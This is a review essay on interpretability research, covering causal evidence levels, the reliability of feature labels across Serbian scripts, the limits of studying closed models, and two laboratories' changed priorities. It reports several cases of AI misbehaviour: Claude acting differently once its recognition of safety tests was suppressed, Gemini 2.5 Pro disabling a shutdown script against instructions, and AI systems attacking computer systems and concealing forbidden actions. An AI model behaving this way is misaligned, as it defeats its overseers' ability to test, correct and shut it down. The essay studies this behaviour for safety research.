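*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about mismatches between measurements and claims. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. The paper's example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

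| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work against new attacks |
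| Counterfactual | The model complied with one harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in this case | The same change would work for other prompts |

An association between activations and refusals is weak evidence that one causes the other, because something else may cause both. If the harmful requests in a dataset are also ruder than the harmless ones, a probe for refusal may be detecting rudeness instead. Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They may intervene on a model by removing a circuit, find that its behaviour changes on their test prompts, and then describe the circuit as the key to the behaviour, though other parts of the model might matter just as much. Joshi and colleagues cite practical failures of this kind, including probes that accurately detect a concept even though steering along the same direction doesn't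 reliably change the behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic when the claim is about a specific edit, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with the edit and see what happens. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous, the researcher needs an edit that changes only this recognition.

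### Labels in two alphabets

The data also limit which concepts researchers can tell apart. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can separate the model's representations of the two. To test whether a feature represents a meaning, researchers need texts in which the meaning stays the same while the form changes.

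Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with a paraphrase of each. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and used sparse autoencoders to list the features active at the last token. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either.

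| What differs between the sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

If each sentence has 15 active features, an overlap of 0.39 means that about eight are shared, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. Many of these features seem to be common to several languages, like the grammatical features Brinkmann and colleagues found. The pattern also appeared in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B.

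The labels on autoencoder features were less reliable. A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand, so another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. Karne selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the sentence's content. If the label is right, the feature should also activate for the same sentence in Serbian. These features failed to activate for the Serbian versions up to four times as often as for an English paraphrase. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often for Serbian in Cyrillic script as for the same words in Latin script. The problem was worse in later layers and could not be detected from the labels.

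The fourfold difference is probably too high. Karne chose features that had already responded to English and Russian, which gave those languages an advantage, and acknowledges that the figure is an upper bound. A feature that responded earlier in the sentence but not at the last token also counted as a miss. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have the selection problem, because Karne used neither Serbian version to choose the features. These differences matter in practice because someone who relied on a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could miss deception in a language that was rare in the training data.

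### From one model to the next

General descriptions of a mechanism have transferred between models better than lists of its specific components. Pythia-1b and Gemma 2B both use an attention head to carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb, but the head's position in Pythia does not reveal its position in Gemma. Other findings, such as emergent misalignment and the J-space, have transferred less reliably.

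To check a finding, other researchers need access to the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine which conclusions researchers can draw from a closed model, which they can use only by sending it text and receiving text back. A closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, because if one chatbot can do a task, then some system can do it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues identify three obstacles to using closed models for most other purposes.

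One problem is that the model may change. Accuracy on a test about prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies also retire old models, including both of those versions of GPT-3.5, and nobody can then repeat the experiments.

Researchers also can't be sure that the language model itself produced the behaviour. A chatbot may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a correct sum might be little evidence that the network can add. Finally, researchers can't get a closed model's probabilities, so they can't use the minimal-pair method.

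These objections weaken some experiments on closed models more than others. McCoy and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare answers, and any hidden instructions would have been present for both. Their comparison is therefore more reliable than one between GPT-4 and another company's model, although it still applies only to the version they tested. Researchers need the weights to study internal mechanisms, and may also need the training data to study generalisation.

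Access alone doesn't lead researchers to repeat experiments, and those who do have had few places to publish the results. BlackboxNLP (2026) therefore ran a reproducibility challenge alongside its workshop. It invited researchers to take a published study and strengthen its baselines, remove parts of the method to see which mattered, try it on other models and languages, or measure success differently. The organisers welcomed negative results, but they also cited a 2025 study in which closer examination supported a doubted method. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers choose the right features.

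### Can anyone explain a whole model?

Even if every finding were reliable, researchers might never combine the findings into an explanation of a large model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such a model has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Some evidence supports their doubt. Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, while inneratom-ai's measurements imply that the largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict one token well.

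The doubt is stronger for whole models than for single behaviours. Yao and colleagues could account for most of Pythia-1b's choice between "is" and "are" with very few components. Futrell and Mahowald's comparison of language models with fruit flies suggests that such partial explanations may be enough for many scientific purposes. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies without a short description of everything that happens in one. Similarly, a linguist who wants to know whether a network uses one mechanism for questions and relative clauses doesn't need to know how it stores the capital of France. Partial explanations are less reassuring to someone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour, because the danger might lie in a part that nobody has explained.

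Cammarata is more hopeful about full understanding, and says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata proposes studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a scale that people couldn't manage, so no one person would have to hold the whole explanation in mind. But understanding most neurons individually is only a start, because a model's behaviour depends on how they work together.

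Partial understanding has also been useful to engineers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples. In a 2013 study, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

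In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer entire networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons. The team was disappointed by the progress of this work, including its own. Models had also begun to do things that were more urgent to study, such as recognising when they were being tested, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.

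Sparse autoencoders were the team's main example of slow progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving them and measured success by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. It later concluded that this measure gave little indication of whether the features were useful. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering things that researchers didn't think to look for.

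The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", practical tests on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones. In one example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it often recognised that they were tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, Claude misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

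Sometimes the team could explain a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning showed that the model was confused because it had also been told to finish a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers clarified that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

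Méloux and colleagues point out that even a result that looks useful can be spurious if researchers don't compare it with anything. In the test with Sonnet 4.5, the subtraction might have caused misbehaviour as a side effect while the model still recognised the tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty. One way to check would be to subtract random directions of the same size.

The team still supports some basic science. It encourages researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then test their findings with a practical task or a prediction that could prove wrong. It regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and wants some researchers to continue it. But it asks for a stronger justification for work on very small models, which may have quirks that larger ones lack. That last request is sensible for people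 who want to make future systems safe, but it would be bad advice for studying how grammar can be learned, because small models are often the only ones whose training data researchers can control.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. The experience of Lindsey's team gives some support to both views. The team spent a month or two exploring the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before it found a direction in activation space associated with the character a chatbot plays. It then tested practical uses of the finding, such as whether strengthening the direction makes the model harder to manipulate.

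Anthropic announced its own change a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer only by splitting them into parts.

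Neither laboratory has shown that full understanding is impossible. DeepMind's team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says the practical and ambitious approaches each get something right and miss something.

Some practical questions also depend on a model's internal mechanisms. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it can no longer answer questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the models' answers could easily have missed this.
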